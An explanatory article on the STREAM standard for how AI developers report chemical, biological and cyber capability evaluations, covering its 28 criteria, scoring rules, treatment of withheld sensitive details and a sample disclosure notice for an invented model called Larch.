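*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. It drew on an earlier checklist by one of the paper's authors and on comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

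| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | Who the attacker might be, what scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key and how graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The version of the model, the safeguards active during the test and the methods used to draw out its ability |
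| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the uncertainty around them and the number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why the developer made no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, and any notable disagreements about it |

An assessor gives one point for each criterion the developer satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none otherwise. On one criterion, for example, a developer gets half a point if it states whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous capability. To get the full point, it must specify the score ranges, justify them briefly and say whether it set them before running the test. Anthropic's limits of 50% and 80% for its longer virology assignments define such ranges.

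Not every criterion applies to every test. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline, for instance, needs no information about how graders judged written answers, which leaves 20 of the 28 criteria. If an assessor added up the points, a developer that met all of these except the one about what would prove its conclusion wrong would score 19 out of 20. That omission could matter more than several other items combined, so readers should look at the individual grades as well as the total.

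McCaslin and colleagues count only what a developer includes in a single document. If the developer uses a published test but leaves out the human scores from the original paper, it gets no credit for them. This prevents the loss of important details, which could easily happen if a company put its warning in one document and its scores in another. To check whether the criteria were clear, five people used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues then revised the wording.

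STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not the safety of a model or the quality of its tests. A developer could get full marks for a badly flawed evaluation by describing it in enough detail for outsiders to see the flaws. STREAM doesn't formally cover cybersecurity, although it says extending it would be fairly easy. OpenAI's August notice would score poorly because it gave a conclusion but no test details. The standard is a little harsh on a short early warning, but its questions about what would confirm or disprove a finding are appropriate even for a one-page notice.

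### What developers have to withhold

Some test details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues give examples such as instructions for acquiring chemical or biological weapons, details of critical steps in an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. In cybersecurity, a developer should not describe a newly discovered flaw before the software's maintainers have had a chance to fix it. OpenAI also withholds details that could help people bypass its safeguards.

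Under STREAM, a developer loses no points for leaving out sensitive information if it gives the information to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. Developers can also publish a sample question with the dangerous parts removed, provided readers can still see how difficult it is. The public then has to trust the independent body as well as the company.

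Most of the information missing from the August notice was not obviously sensitive. Nobody can learn how to break into a computer from a score or a probability, and OpenAI published Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench less than four weeks later. A high score could attract attackers to a model, but so could a public warning that the model may be Critical.

### A model notice

The notice below concerns an invented AI model called Larch. The developer's assessors were able to estimate the probability that Larch is Critical, so the developer gives that probability. If they had no credible basis for an estimate, the developer should say so instead. The limit for lifting the restriction is 2 successes on 60 new systems. If Larch stays within that limit, the developer can be about 95% confident that its success rate on such systems is below roughly 10%, the level that triggers a flag.

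| Element | Text of the notice | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Larch may have Critical hacking ability, but we have not confirmed it | Many people will read only this line |
| What we measured | On 2 March, Larch broke into 6 of 40 practice systems without human help. That is 15%, with a 95% margin of 7% to 29%. Our policy treats 10% or more as a flag. | Readers can see how strong the evidence is |
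| What we assumed | Attackers can remove Larch's safeguards, and real systems are about as hard to break into as our practice systems. We have not confirmed the second assumption. | The finding may change if an assumption is wrong |
| Worst case | Larch came close on 12 other systems. If better tools had let it succeed on all of them, it would have broken into 18 of 40, or 45%. This assumes its other 22 failures were genuine. | Readers can see what the highest figure depends on |
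| Best estimate | Our six assessors put the chance that Larch is Critical at between 5% and 45%, with a median of 20%. We have no reliable estimate of the chance of a serious attack. | Readers are less likely to mistake the worst case for a forecast, or capability for risk |
| Action | We are limiting Larch to vetted security researchers, as we do with every flagged model. | Readers will know that the restriction is not extra evidence of danger |
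| What we withheld | We have left out details of the systems and flaws. A government institute has seen them and confirms that this summary is accurate. | Outsiders have some assurance without information that would help attackers |
| Review | By 13 April, an outside laboratory will test Larch on 60 new systems. We will lift the restriction if it breaks into 2 or fewer, and classify it as Critical if it breaks into 15 or more. For any result in between, we will keep the restriction and publish a date for the next test. | A deadline keeps the restriction from continuing unexamined, and limits set in advance make it harder for us to reinterpret the result |
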